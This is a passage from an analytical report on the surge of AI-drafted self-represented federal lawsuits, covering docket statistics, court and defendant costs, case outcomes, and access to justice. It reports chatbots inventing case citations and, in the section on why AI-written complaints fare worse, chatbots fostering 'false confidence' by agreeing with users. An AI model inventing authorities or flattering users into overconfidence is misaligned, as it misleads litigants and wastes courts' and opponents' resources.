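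Zhang and colleagues also point to household spending on legal services, which was 12.1% above its earlier trend in 2025 after inflation. They read this as a sign that self-representation has added to paid legal work instead of replacing it. The measure is far too broad to settle the question, because it includes the more than $100 billion a year that households spend on lawyers for everything from divorces and wills to house sales. If lawyers had lost $20,000 in fees on each of the 18,280 self-represented cases above the long-run average, the loss would be about $370 million, or a third of 1% of the total.

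The number of cases could also rise because a few people file repeatedly. Shah and Levy matched last names and found that existing self-represented litigants were filing more often, but that this effect was small compared with the arrival of new ones. Cohen-Sasson found that 79.4% of the complaints with strong signs of AI drafting came from plaintiffs whose names had not appeared before in the sample, compared with 70.2% of the other complaints. But the sample contains only self-represented complaints, so someone who had always used a lawyer before would also count as a first-time filer.

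### How much AI use the explanation requires

The AI-written text in complaints is the most direct evidence that chatbots are involved, and none of the rival explanations accounts for it. But such text does not prove that AI caused a lawsuit, because people who would have sued anyway can also use a chatbot.

The amount of AI use limits how much of the rise AI drafting could explain. If AI were responsible for every self-represented case above the FY2005–2022 average, it would account for 26% of self-represented cases in FY2024 and 44% in FY2025, based on the official counts. At least that share of self-represented people would have to be using AI, and a larger share if some people who would have sued anyway also used it.

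The Stanford researchers estimated that 19% of self-represented complaints in Santa Clara County in 2024 contained AI-written text. That is below the 26% needed for AI to explain the whole early rise, even though people there probably took up chatbots earlier than most. Either the researchers missed much of the AI-written text, or many people took a chatbot's advice but wrote the complaint themselves, or something other than AI caused part of the early rise. By 2026 the figure was 72%, more than enough to explain the rise. State and federal plaintiffs differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that AI drafting could account for much more of the recent growth than of the growth in the first two years.

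## What the filings cost courts and opponents

Suppose the man with the credit-report problem has a chatbot answer the bureau's motion to dismiss and takes the resulting 60 pages to the courthouse. A member of the clerk's staff checks for a signature and case number, scans the pages, and labels the document as a motion, a response, an exhibit or something else. The label matters because a motion stays on the judge's list of pending work until somebody rules on it. If the title doesn't make clear what the document is for, the staff member has to read enough to find out.

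The court's filing system then alerts the bureau's lawyers, who have to read all 60 pages too. A law clerk or staff attorney usually reads them before the judge does. Often a magistrate judge writes a recommendation. The man has 14 days to object, and a chatbot can draft the objection in minutes. If he objects, a district judge must consider the disputed points from scratch, so two judges may read the same argument.

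Judges can rarely reject a complaint just because it is too long. The federal rules call for a "short and plain statement of the claim", and in 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota found that a complaint by a man named Guertin was neither short nor plain. It added that if length and complexity had been the only defects, it would have let him rewrite the complaint, which would have given the judge a second version to read. Overlong complaints are an old problem, and the ruling quotes Judge Patrick Schiltz of the same court, who insisted in 2011 that the rule "has the force of law, and it must be followed."

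Invented citations take law clerks longer to check than real ones. When a brief cites a real decision, the clerk opens it and reads the relevant page. If a search finds nothing, the clerk has to keep looking, because the plaintiff may have mistyped a page number or cited an unpublished ruling that one database lacks. The clerk tries the parties' names, then the docket number, then another database. If nothing turns up, the judge may order an explanation from the plaintiff, read it and decide on a penalty. None of this work helps the judge decide the plaintiff's underlying claim.

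Judges have complained that fake citations distract from the merits of their cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). At the end of 2025, Damien Charlotin's database listed an estimated 712 court decisions worldwide about AI-invented content, roughly 90% of them from that year. In each decision, a judge had to spend part of the ruling on the problem.

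### Donald Sauve's two lawsuits

The best-known example of the extra work is the case of Donald Sauve, a 69-year-old from Minnesota whom the New York Times profiled in May 2026. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* retells his story. After a divorce, Sauve sued his ex-wife, her lawyer and a state judge in federal court. In a handwritten complaint, he asked for $275,000 in damages. The court dismissed the case within a month because it lacked jurisdiction, the legal power to hear it.

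Three months later Sauve sued again, this time with help from ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The new complaint was neatly typed, and he added 50 more filings. One of them, a "Case Law Synthesis", compiled precedents that supposedly supported him. Somebody at the court had to read every filing, and a clerk had to caption it and enter it in the public docket, as TechSpot notes.

Schiltz, by then the court's chief judge, dismissed the second case in a 14-page ruling. He wrote that a plaintiff cannot "dump hundreds of pages of documents on a court" and expect it to search them for a claim. He also ordered that any further papers from Sauve be "shredded without any additional notice", a restriction that judges reserve for people who file abusively.

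Better drafting was unlikely to save the case, because federal courts generally can't review a state court's divorce rulings and judges are immune from damages for the decisions they make in court. Chatbots helped Sauve produce many more pages, but the court still had no more power to help him. Sauve, who was living in his car, told the Times he planned to produce "SCOTUS-grade" filings, meaning good enough for the US Supreme Court.

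The same man sued over the same divorce with and without AI, so his case allows an unusually direct comparison. But it is also extreme, and someone who files one clear complaint and loses quietly doesn't make the news. Gizmodo's *Random People Armed with AI and No Lawyer Are Reportedly Filling Judicial* described him as "straight from central casting" and the Times story as bordering on mean.

### Two judges' views

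Schiltz told the Times that he considers the trend "an existential threat to the federal courts." Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, is much less worried. She has also noticed more filings from people without lawyers. She attributes the increase partly to AI because she recognizes its prose and sometimes finds invented cases and quotations. But she told Kim (2026), in *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits*, that she is "actually seeing better-drafted pleadings."

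Before chatbots, some self-represented people filed handwritten pages that were close to gibberish, and judges had to decipher them because they have a duty to read such filings generously. Braswell now gets through AI-drafted motions faster than motions people wrote themselves. She has to check them carefully for errors, but she can generally understand the arguments better, which she says probably lets her help the people who filed them more.

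Self-represented people used to mumble at hearings when she asked why they wanted a particular piece of evidence. Now they rehearse with a chatbot and answer confidently. Kim reports that many other judges also find AI-assisted cases easier to rule on.

Schiltz and Braswell could both be right, because they are describing different parts of the workload. A chatbot can make each page easier to read and also lead people to file many more pages. It saves a judge the most time when someone has a sound claim but writes badly. In a case like Sauve's, there was no sound claim, so clearer writing could save little time, and the 50 extra filings did almost nothing but add work.

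### What the docket entries show

Shah and Levy measured how much activity the new cases bring by matching 46 million docket entries to individual cases. They could do this fully for 54 of the 94 federal district courts. Those 54 courts handle about 80% of self-represented non-prisoner cases. They counted the entries in the first 180 days of each case, then compared cases filed in April to June 2025 with the average before ChatGPT.

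| Type of case | Entries per case, before | Entries per case, 2025 | Change | Entries per court, before | Entries per court, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All self-represented | 16.9 | 23.3 | +38% | about 1,030 | about 2,650 | +158% |
| Self-represented, "simple" | 16.4 | 24.3 | +48% | 802 | 2,234 | +179% |
| Self-represented, "complex" | 19.0 | 19.2 | +1% | 227 | 413 | +82% |
| Represented | 18.2 | 22.5 | +23% | – | – | – |

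The per-court counts cover one quarter's cases, and those in the top row are the sums of the simple and complex groups. The average court gained about 1,600 entries a quarter, or roughly 26 each working day.

The 158% figure has caused confusion. 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System* presented it as the increase in activity within each case and concluded that the workload could be even higher than the rise in cases suggests. Kim similarly wrote that filings "within those cases" had more than doubled. But the 158% already includes the rise in cases:

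entries per court = cases per court × entries per case

2.58 = 1.87 × 1.38

The number of entries per court in self-represented cases rose by 158%, as The Decoder and TechSpot correctly report. This figure combines a rise of about 87% in cases per court with a rise of 38% in entries per case, so adding the growth in cases to it would count that growth twice.

The 158% also comes from a single quarter, the latest one with a full 180 days of data. Over the whole period from late 2022 to mid-2025, entries per court averaged 64% above the earlier level, the figure that Gizmodo used. Shah and Levy write that the effects on docket activity began only in 2025, and they suggest that AI took time to spread. If so, people learned to start lawsuits with chatbots before they learned to pursue them that way. The 38% rise in entries per case should be checked against later quarters, since it appeared close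 to the end of the data.

Nearly 90% of the added entries came from the "simple" types of case, where people had often sued without lawyers before. Shah and Levy take this as a sign that AI lets people produce more documents in easier cases. But the contrast with the "complex" group may be weaker than it looks, because most of the Vermont immigration suits count as complex and can be very short. One filed in February 2025 had only three entries. If Vermont is among the 54 courts and its roughly 250 suits a quarter averaged five entries each, the other complex cases would have averaged about 23, up about a fifth, whereas the average for the whole complex group barely rose.

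Cases with lawyers on both sides also grew, from 18.2 docket entries per case to 22.5. The increase was smaller than in self-represented cases, but there are about four times as many cases with lawyers on both sides. If the 54 courts have the same mix as the country, these cases added about 17 entries for every self-represented case (4 × 4.3). Self-represented cases added about 14 on the same basis, counting both the additional cases and the additional entries in them. Lawyers may therefore have added as much to the dockets as people without lawyers did.

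This calculation is rough, but it supports part of Georgetown Law's criticism of the study. Georgetown Law objects to calling self-represented people a "burden" and says this blames them for using the one resource they can afford. It also points to companies that may be using AI to file debt collection suits in bulk. Those suits mostly go to state courts, so they can't explain the federal figures. Even so, a court that wants to receive fewer documents should look at lawyers' filings as well.

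### From entries to hours

The number of docket entries is a poor measure of judges' work. The count treats short notices and long motions alike, and it includes the judge's own orders. The published figures also don't show who filed each entry. When a self-represented plaintiff sues a company, some of the 23.3 entries are the company's motions.

A few extreme cases could also explain most of the increase in the average. If one case in eight gained 50 entries, as Sauve's second lawsuit did, the average would rise by about six, almost the whole increase, even if the other seven did not change. A median would show whether the typical case had grown, but Shah and Levy report only averages. Courts need more staff if many cases are slightly longer, but might need only page limits if a few are enormous.

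Braswell's experience matters here because the total work also depends on the time that each entry takes:

hours = cases × entries per case × hours per entry

If clearer writing cut the time per entry by more than about 27%, a judge would spend less time on each self-represented case than before, despite the extra entries. Offsetting the rise in cases as well would take a cut of about 61%, which is hard to believe when somebody also has to check the citations. Self-represented cases probably take more of the courts' time in total than before, but nobody has published the hours that would show how much more.

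### Cases take as long as before

If the courts were falling behind, cases should be taking longer. Shah and Levy found no sign of this in cases filed through mid-2025.

Measuring recent cases is tricky because many are still open. Researchers who averaged the length of finished cases would find that the newest ones had ended remarkably fast, simply because the slow ones hadn't ended yet. Shah and Levy avoid this by choosing a fixed period, such as 180 days, and leaving out every case filed too recently to have been open that long. For the remaining cases they calculate:

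share resolved = cases that ended within 180 days ÷ all cases filed at least 180 days before the data end

After a dip during the pandemic, this share was within its FY2015 to FY2019 range for cases filed without lawyers from FY2023 to FY2025. Results were similar for periods of 90 and 365 days and for cases with lawyers, so the new lawsuits did not visibly delay other cases. The 365-day test includes no cases filed in 2025, when the number of entries per case jumped, so it can't show whether cases from that year have slowed down.

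The share of self-represented cases that end within 180 days has held steady as the total has grown, so the number ending that quickly has roughly doubled, from about 2,000 a quarter to more than 4,000. Judges and their staff may have worked longer hours or spent less time on each case. Some cases, like the Vermont suit that ended by agreement after 85 days, may have needed little work from them. Stable timing does not prove that people are getting the same attention, because a judge can keep cases moving at the same speed by reading less carefully.

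Shah has nevertheless warned that courts "will basically have to grind to a halt", according to Dupré, in *MIT Expert Warns Courts “Will Basically Have to Grind to a Halt”*. Levy told 404 Media, more mildly, that AI may let more people into court at the price of a longer wait. The data don't yet show a longer queue, but queues can grow suddenly. In the simplest mathematical model, the average wait is proportional to:

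*u* / (1 − *u*)

In a queueing model, when the share of a court's capacity in use rises from 80% to 90%, the wait more than doubles, from 4 units to 9, and at 95% it reaches 19. Real courts differ from this model because judges can deal with urgent or easy cases first. But a court could still absorb several years of growth with little delay and then slow down sharply. Nobody knows how close the federal courts are to that point.

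Braswell's court may soon provide a test if its civil filings double this year to 7,000, as its chief magistrate judge expects, according to The Denver Focal. Many will be petitions from immigration detainees, which often need a quick decision and so can delay other cases.

### What opponents pay

In the United States, each side normally pays its own lawyer even if it wins. A defendant who receives many weak motions therefore pays a lawyer to read and answer them. At the average rate of $292 an hour, spending one hour on each of 50 added filings would cost $14,600. Individuals can face these bills too, and the defendants in Sauve's case included his ex-wife.

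Employers are the best-documented group of opponents. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reports that Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, counted 49% more self-represented employment lawsuits in 2025 than in 2024. Kristin White, a partner at the firm in Denver, said such a case can cost about 10% to 15% more to defend than a typical employment claim. These plaintiffs ask for larger settlements, file more motions and fight harder over evidence. White said one case, now on appeal, would already be over if the other side had had a lawyer.

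Plaintiffs' use of AI can itself lead to disputes. Employers' lawyers may demand a plaintiff's conversations with a chatbot to check whether they contradict the complaint. Bloomberg Law reports that a Michigan judge protected such conversations from disclosure in one discrimination case.

Landlords and other housing providers also face more self-represented suits. The law firm Seyfarth Shaw found that those filed under the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against housing discrimination, rose by 69% in the first nine months of 2025. Seyfarth's Minh Vu, who defends businesses against disability discrimination claims, told Strom that her team had handled at least four cases against plaintiffs using AI since mid-2025. She called them "all-out, scorched-earth litigations" and said that some replies arrived within an hour of her filings.

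A lawyer paid a share of the winnings has reason to avoid hopeless motions, because they waste the lawyer's own time. Vu said AI removes this restraint. Some plaintiffs also come to believe they have a strong position because AI generates fake cases that support them.

Lawyers for mortgage servicers, the companies that collect loan payments, also say they find fabricated citations and debunked arguments throughout recent self-represented lawsuits (Lee, 2026, *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain*). Defendants still pay to answer arguments that courts have rejected many times, because a judge may treat an unanswered point as conceded.

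In one California case, the opposing law firm, Arnold & Porter, sought over $210,000 for the hours its lawyers spent checking invented citations and answering what the judge called "bad faith" litigation. The plaintiff, a Chinese man, had sued ICANN, the organization that oversees internet domain names, and Verisign, which runs the .com registry. He claimed that they had wrongly denied him every single-character address from "a.com" to "z.com" and "1.com" to "9.com". He repeatedly cited fake cases, even after apologizing for AI-generated errors, and filed duplicate motions.

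The judge awarded just over $66,000, less than a third of that sum. The man appealed with a 456-page brief, most of it copied from motions he had already filed. The judge had previously criticized at least two of those motions for invented citations. Strom reports that the man also said he was training five more people to use AI to sue the firm's clients, and at least two other plaintiffs have since sued Verisign.

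The award was the largest against a self-represented person in Charlotin's database at the time, so it is a poor guide to the typical case. Charlotin told Strom that many of the self-represented people whom courts punish over AI are also "vexatious litigants", people who sue repeatedly without good reason. Some of them would have filed too much even without a chatbot, but they probably wouldn't have submitted 456 pages at once.

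Most of the figures on opponents' costs come from law firms paid to defend such cases. These firms know the bills best, but they have a reason to make the threat sound large. ArentFox Schiff's *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts*, an alert for businesses, attributes the words "existential threat" to "federal court judges", although the phrase is Schiltz's. The 49% and 69% increases are in the number of lawsuits, not the cost of each one. White only suspects that most of the plaintiffs her colleagues face used AI, and her estimate doesn't separate the cost of AI from the cost of facing somebody without a lawyer.

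The docket data offer an independent check on these figures. Before ChatGPT, self-represented cases had slightly fewer entries in their first 180 days than cases with lawyers (16.9 compared with 18.2). By mid-2025 they had slightly more (23.3 compared with 22.5). If legal bills rise roughly in line with the number of entries, White's figure of an extra 10% to 15% is believable for an average case, while Vu's scorched-earth cases must be exceptions. An employer that faces many such suits still pays more overall, because each case is more expensive and there are more of them.

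Settlement talks can become more expensive too. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, told Kim about a plaintiff who wanted $700,000 for a slip and fall in a store, far more than the case was worth. When Goddard asked whether the figure came from ChatGPT, the plaintiff mumbled, "Well …". She then explained the law and suggested a lower amount. A plaintiff who insists on an inflated figure may turn down a fair offer, and then both sides pay for months of further litigation.

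British lawyers describe the same problem. One family lawyer told the Law Gazette, a trade publication for solicitors in England and Wales, that every case now has three parties: "Client, opposition and AI." Richard Dawson, who advises law firms on AI, called the problem "rampant" and said that courts are using AI to clear their backlogs while AI-written documents flood in. They were talking about family courts, but employment tribunals, which hear workers' claims against their employers, are at least as exposed. Bringing a claim there is free, and a worker who loses doesn't usually have to pay the employer's legal costs, so an employer can face just as much paperwork with even less chance of recovering what it spends.

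### More filings on both sides

Shah and Levy worry about an "arms race" in which each side uses AI to file more because the other does. Suppose a plaintiff files five extra motions that took almost no time or money to write. The defendant's lawyers use AI to answer all five cheaply and add three of their own. Neither side gains an advantage, but the judge has eight more motions to decide. Cheaper drafting for lawyers would lower the defendant's bill without reducing the court's work.

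The docket figures don't yet show an arms race between self-represented people and lawyers. In their conclusion, Shah and Levy raise the possibility that lawyers are already responding to self-represented people with more filings of their own, citing the 23% rise in entries per represented case. But those cases have no self-represented party, so the rise can't be a response to one. Earlier in the paper, they write that the notable pattern is "not that one side is reacting to the other." Lawyers may be using AI against each other, or writing more because it takes less effort. To find an arms race, researchers would have to check whether a burst of filings from one side leads to a burst from the other in individual cases.

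Law360's *First Steps For Companies Facing AI-Assisted Pro Se Suits*, by lawyers at Stradley Ronon, advises companies to assess every such claim early and consistently to control costs while responding fairly. A company that identifies a sound claim in the first week can settle it before either side has written much.

Shah and Levy also worry that federal agencies will fall behind, because people with chatbots can sue an agency faster than it can hire lawyers. They write that the largest increases came in civil rights, immigration and benefits appeals, which are disproportionately cases against federal defendants. Their claim fits the Vermont suits well but is wrong about benefits, since Zhang and colleagues' figures imply that far fewer people now appeal Social Security decisions without a lawyer. Civil rights suits did grow steeply, but many are against private employers, police officers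 and local governments.

Lawsuits over delayed immigration applications may lengthen the wait for applicants who didn't sue, and court dockets don't record that delay. If the agency ends a suit by deciding the plaintiff's application, its lawyers don't have to defend the case. But unless the agency has spare staff, the officer who handles that application has to set another one aside.

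## How the cases end

The ABA Journal, citing a 2018 study published by the University of Chicago Law School, reports that self-represented plaintiffs lost 96% of the time from 1998 to 2017. People can use that figure to argue that nearly all of the new lawsuits are hopeless, in which case courts and opponents are bearing this burden for very little benefit.

### The 96% figure

The study leaves out prisoners and counts only federal civil cases that ended in a judgment. It therefore excludes settlements, cases that judges dismissed because the plaintiff stopped pursuing them, and other endings that don't normally produce a judgment. Defendants won 82% of these judgments and self-represented plaintiffs won 3%. The rest went partly to both sides or had no recorded winner. Without those, defendants won about 96% and plaintiffs about 4%.

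Neither number includes plaintiffs who settled, such as one who accepted $5,000 from a former employer, so 96% is not the chance of leaving court with nothing. Strong cases may also be more likely to settle, which would make the cases that reach judgment weaker on average.

When both sides had lawyers, plaintiffs won 51% of judgments. Comparing that with the rate for plaintiffs without lawyers exaggerates how much a lawyer helps, because people without lawyers tend to bring the kinds of cases that plaintiffs usually lose. In civil rights cases, plaintiffs won 18% of judgments when both sides had lawyers and 2% when only the defendant had one. In employment discrimination cases, the figures were 13% and 2%. Part of the remaining gap exists because lawyers paid a share of the winnings turn away weak cases.

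More recent figures for employment suits are similar. *AI fuels rise in pro se employment lawsuits, report finds* (2026) describes an analysis by Lex Machina, a company that compiles litigation data. Self-represented plaintiffs brought 16% of federal employment suits in 2025, up from under 10% in 2021. They lost on the merits more than 40 times for every win. The ratio was similar in the previous five-year period and slightly worse from 2009 to 2015.

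### Counting only cases that have had time to end

Unfinished cases can distort comparisons of outcomes as well as of how long cases take. Cases that end quickly appear in the data first, and they tend to end badly for the plaintiff. A judge can dismiss a complaint within weeks, whereas a settlement may follow months of exchanging evidence.

Shah and Levy point out that the 2018 study left out pending cases. This has little effect over two decades, because nearly all the older cases had ended, but it would badly distort a comparison of 2025 with 2015. For example, if half of all cases are dismissed after six months and the other half settle after 18 months, the only finished cases among those filed a year ago are dismissals. A researcher who looked only at finished cases would conclude that the dismissal rate had doubled from 50% to 100%, although nothing had changed.

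They therefore apply to outcomes the same 180-day window that they use for timing:

share of an outcome = cases that ended that way within 180 days ÷ all cases that ended within 180 days

A 2016 case that settled after two years doesn't count, because two years have not yet passed for a 2025 case.

This makes the comparison fair, but it limits the results to cases that end quickly. Before ChatGPT, about 8,000 of the roughly 25,000 self-represented cases filed each year ended within 180 days. That is about a third, or 40% in the 54 courts with full docket data. Cases that end this quickly have seldom reached summary judgment, let alone trial, so the results don't show whether chatbots help people who get past a motion to dismiss. A longer window would include more of those people but exclude the newest cases, in which AI use was probably highest. Shah and Levy repeat their analysis of timing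 with a 365-day window, but not their analysis of outcomes.

### More dismissals and more settlements

| Outcome within 180 days | Share before ChatGPT | Share after | Cases per quarter, before | Cases per quarter, April–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal by a judge | about 60% | 63% | about 1,200 | over 2,500 |
| Settlement | about 20% | 23% | about 390 | over 900 |
| Loss for the self-represented side | 19% | 13% | – | – |
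| Win for the self-represented side | under 1% | under 1% | – | – |
| All | 100% | 100% | about 2,000 | over 4,000 |

Shah and Levy expected cheaper drafting to bring in weaker cases, but found little evidence of this, because the mix of outcomes is about the same for the new cases as for the old ones. Georgetown Law sees a possible improvement in the same numbers, since self-represented people are losing less often and settling more often. It argues that better outcomes would make it harder to call these people a burden, and that Shah and Levy never show that AI led to weaker cases.

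Georgetown Law leaves out the dismissals, which rose by three percentage points. A judge who grants a motion to dismiss has ruled against the plaintiff, whether the clerk's office records a dismissal or a judgment for the defendant, so it makes sense to add the two categories together. Their combined share fell from 79% to 76%, an improvement of about three points rather than six.

Even some of that may come from a change in who represents themselves. Shah and Levy's categories appear to include defendants without lawyers, who often lose quickly by failing to respond. Cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from about 19% of self-represented cases before ChatGPT to 9% in FY2025. If 60% of those cases ended in a quick loss, compared with 10% of the others, the change in the mix alone would lower the overall share of quick losses from 19% to about 14%, without any plaintiff doing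 better. The real effect of the mix is probably smaller, because the 13% in the table is an average over years when the mix was still changing.

Some of the cases counted as settlements may be immigration delay suits that both sides agreed to drop once the agency had decided the application. Vermont alone received about 250 delay suits a quarter. If half of them counted as settlements within 180 days, they would explain about a quarter of the national increase. Shah and Levy write that leaving Vermont out does not change any of their results qualitatively, but they show this only for filings.

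The number of quick endings doubled. About 510 of the roughly 2,000 additional endings each quarter were settlements, or one in four, compared with about one in five before the increase. The additional cases therefore settled at least as often as the earlier ones, which is strong evidence against the claim that almost all the new lawsuits are worthless.

A settlement doesn't prove that a claim was sound, because a defendant may pay to avoid legal fees. At $292 an hour, 30 hours of work on a motion to dismiss costs $8,760, so a company certain of winning can still save money by paying the plaintiff $3,000. The published figures don't include settlement amounts, so they don't show how many people received serious compensation. They do show that judges dismissed about 1,300 more cases a quarter as the number of cases grew, or between two and three for every additional settlement.

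### Complaints with signs of AI drafting

Shah and Levy compare two periods, and their later period includes many people who never used AI. Cohen-Sasson instead uses the writing-style score to pick out complaints that look AI-written and compares them with others filed after ChatGPT's release. The main comparison covers freely drafted complaints in civil rights cases and cases under other federal statutes.

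| | Flagged as AI-written | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| Finished cases | 406 | 1,911 |
| Share ending in dismissal | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Share ending before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff's share of clear judgments | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The flagged complaints cite 37% more court decisions, statutes and regulations for their length than the others. The count may include invented cases as well as real ones. The pattern reverses on court forms, where flagged complaints have 4.44 citations per 1,000 words and the others have 5.79.

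Judges dismissed the flagged complaints more often, despite their extra citations. The gap was 7.5 percentage points, or about 30 of the 406 cases. Allowing for chance, the true gap could be between about 2 and 13 points. Most of the gap comes from a catch-all category, "other dismissal", which accounts for 45.3% of flagged cases and 40.0% of the rest. It is therefore hard to tell from the records why judges dismissed more of the flagged complaints.

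The win rates are much less informative because only 47 of the flagged cases ended in a clear judgment for one side. Plaintiffs won three of those (6.4%), and one more win would have raised the rate to 8.5% and erased the difference. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 17%, so AI could be hurting plaintiffs' chances or doubling them.

Law360 Pulse reported that plaintiffs won 6.4% of lawsuits filed using AI, but that figure counts three wins among only the 47 judgments. Among all 406 finished cases, three wins is less than 1%, which is in line with Shah and Levy's figure. Levy told Law360 Pulse that self-represented people still win only very rarely.

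### Two problems with the comparison

Cohen-Sasson does not correct for unfinished cases, and acknowledges that this could affect the results. About a quarter of the sample's cases from after ChatGPT's release were still open. This matters mainly because the share of complaints with a flag rose over time, which makes flagged cases newer on average. A larger share of the finished cases must therefore have ended quickly among flagged complaints than among unflagged ones.

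This could produce a large gap by itself. Suppose judges eventually dismiss 55% of both kinds of complaint, always quickly, and the other 45% end slowly. Suppose also that 40% of flagged complaints and 20% of the others are too recent for a slow ending. Among finished cases, the dismissal rate would then be 67% for flagged complaints and 60% for the rest. That gap is almost as large as the observed one, even though both groups in the example have the same eventual dismissal rate. The bias would also make flagged cases appear to end at an earlier stage. Comparing complaints filed in the same quarter, over the same 180 days, would remove most of it.

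The other problem is that the score makes mistakes. Flagged complaints made up about 18% of the finished cases, while the rise since before ChatGPT was 13.9 points. This suggests that at least a fifth of the flags are on complaints that people wrote themselves. The unflagged group, in turn, includes AI-written complaints that the score missed. If the mistakes are random, they make the two groups more alike and hide part of the true difference:

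measured gap = true gap × (AI share of flagged complaints − AI share of unflagged complaints)

If 80% of the flagged complaints and 15% of the others were AI-written, a measured gap of 7.5 points would mean a true gap of about 11.5 points.

But the mistakes may not be random, because people whose natural style triggers a flag may bring different cases from everybody else. Someone who copies legal-sounding text from a website, for example, might get a flag and also have a weak claim. Researchers could check this by looking at high-scoring complaints from before ChatGPT. If judges dismissed those more often too, part of the gap would have nothing to do with AI. Cohen-Sasson mentions such complaints as a comparison group but doesn't report how their cases ended.

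The gap in dismissals is consistent with Shah and Levy's finding of little overall change. If 18% of complaints are AI-written and their dismissal rate is 7.5 points higher than the rest, the overall rate rises by only 1.3 points, which fits within the three-point rise Shah and Levy found.

### Why might AI-written complaints do worse?

Cohen-Sasson offers three explanations and says the study can't separate them.

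One explanation is that chatbots improve the writing in a complaint without adding the facts that the plausibility standard requires. This fits the high share of flagged cases that ended before the defendant answered, because that is when judges look for missing facts. If so, many of the plaintiffs had usable claims and could have done better by giving the chatbot more details.

Another possibility is that people are filing weaker cases. Cohen-Sasson told Law360 Pulse that AI removes two filters: the work of writing a complaint, which led many people to give up, and a lawyer who might have warned them that their case was weak. Losing the first filter has mixed effects, because the work also discouraged people with good claims, especially if they were busy or wrote poorly, and may not have stopped a stubborn person with a hopeless claim. Shah and Levy found that the share of cases that settled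 stayed stable, which suggests that the additional cases are not much weaker on average than the old ones, at least among those that end quickly.

The remaining explanation is overconfidence, which a chatbot can encourage by agreeing with its user. Jennifer McCarty, a lawyer at Baker Donelson, told Law360 Pulse that AI can generate "false confidence" and make a defective claim look better than it is. If overconfidence were widespread, one would also expect plaintiffs to turn down reasonable offers and the share of cases that settle to fall, but that share rose slightly. Overconfidence may still explain some cases, or it may affect the decision to sue more than the decision to settle.

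The best way to test the first two explanations would be to read the judges' rulings. Better drafting could save many AI-drafted complaints if they usually fail because they lack facts, but not if they fail because the law gives the plaintiff no claim. To study overconfidence, researchers could give people the same facts, let some of them consult a chatbot, and ask everyone to estimate their chances of winning.

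### What a dismissal decides

A plaintiff with a valid complaint can still have the case dismissed. Lex Machina found that self-represented plaintiffs in employment cases frequently lost on procedural grounds, such as missing the deadline to sue or failing to exhaust administrative remedies, which usually means the worker did not first take the complaint to the government agency that handles job discrimination. A judge who dismisses a suit for failure to exhaust remedies has not decided whether the employer discriminated.

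Cohen-Sasson's definition of dismissal includes cases that the plaintiff stopped pursuing and cases that the court had no power to hear. A person may abandon a good claim because they missed a deadline or ran out of time and energy. Someone who sued in the wrong court may be able to start again in state court. Judges often let plaintiffs correct a complaint and refile it.

Some cases are dismissed because the person suing has already got what they wanted. For example, if the immigration agency approves an application after the applicant sues, the judge may dismiss the case because there is nothing left to decide. The database may still list that case alongside hopeless ones.

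James Tyminski, an Ohio lawyer who represents defendants, told Law360 Pulse about a case his firm defended against a woman who had no lawyer. She filed five or six very long amended complaints, which he believes she used AI to draft. The court struck most of them and then dismissed her whole case. Tyminski thought that with a lawyer "she would have recovered something".

Other AI-drafted complaints survive. Nan Zhong, the Google manager who sued four universities, had approached about 80 lawyers and legal organizations without finding one to take the cases. He hasn't won, but in 2026 a judge partly denied a motion to dismiss one of the suits, so at least some of his claims can go forward.

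To find out how many losing cases were winnable, researchers would need to give lawyers to some people at random and compare the results. Shah and Levy cite such an experiment with tenants facing eviction in a Massachusetts state court. About two thirds of those offered a lawyer kept their homes, compared with about one third of those offered only limited help. Because chance decided who was offered a lawyer, stronger cases can't explain the difference, and many of the tenants who lost their homes after being offered only limited help could probably have kept them with a lawyer. But eviction cases differ greatly from federal lawsuits, and the tenants were defendants.

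## Who gains, and whether filing is access to justice

A good lawyer could have saved some of the lawsuits that fail, but many people can't get one. Bibas, a federal appeals judge, writes in an essay for the Yale Law Journal's online forum that American lawyers have tried for decades to meet this need with free help and have failed. In most other countries, trained non-lawyers help many people who would otherwise have no help, but American rules forbid this as practicing law without a license. So for many people, the realistic alternative to using a chatbot is to drop the claim.

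If so, AI can help people without being as good as a lawyer or even improving anyone's chances. As Cohen-Sasson points out, if more people sue and the success rate stays the same, more people succeed. The number of self-represented cases that settle within 180 days has more than doubled since before ChatGPT.

Suing could still cost these people more than they get from it. Among the additional cases that ended quickly, about one in four settled. At that rate, the average settlement must be at least $1,620 to cover the $405 filing fee (405 ÷ 0.25). That is small compared with the cost of defending a case, but the settlement amounts are unknown. The calculation also leaves out the plaintiff's time and the risk of owing the other side money, and it doesn't apply to people who want something other than money, such as a decision on a green card.

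Some judges see the potential too. In *Jones v. Kankakee County Sheriff's Department*, Michael Scudder (2026) wrote that AI "presents great promise for enhancing access to justice" for people who can't hire a lawyer or represent themselves effectively. He was writing for the federal appeals court in Chicago, where about 60% of recent cases include someone without a lawyer. Solomon Jones had sued local authorities in Illinois over a series of tickets and arrests, and his brief attributed quotations to two decisions that don't contain them.

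Jones denied using AI. The judges doubted him, partly because his brief was so neatly formatted, but they did not punish him. They had no reason to think he meant to mislead them or had the training to check his citations. Scudder added that people without lawyers must still read what they file and take reasonable care to get it right. Jones's lawsuit could resume because a state court had acquitted him, which removed the reason for pausing it, so the case is not evidence of AI's promise.

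Sateesh Nori, a legal aid lawyer in New York, argues that even a legal right to a lawyer leaves many people without one. Since 2017, New York has guaranteed free lawyers to low-income tenants facing eviction, but Nori told the New York Times that up to half of them still come to court alone, The Decoder reports. He sees the real problem as these people having no option but AI. Nori has a stake in the subject, since he gave a talk called "How a Chatbot Can Stop Homelessness" and often works with the founder of a legal AI company, according to the American Arbitration Association's *How AI Tools Can Close the Justice Gap*. The tenants he describes are defendants in state courts, whereas the growth in federal courts came from people who chose to sue.

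### Who the new plaintiffs are

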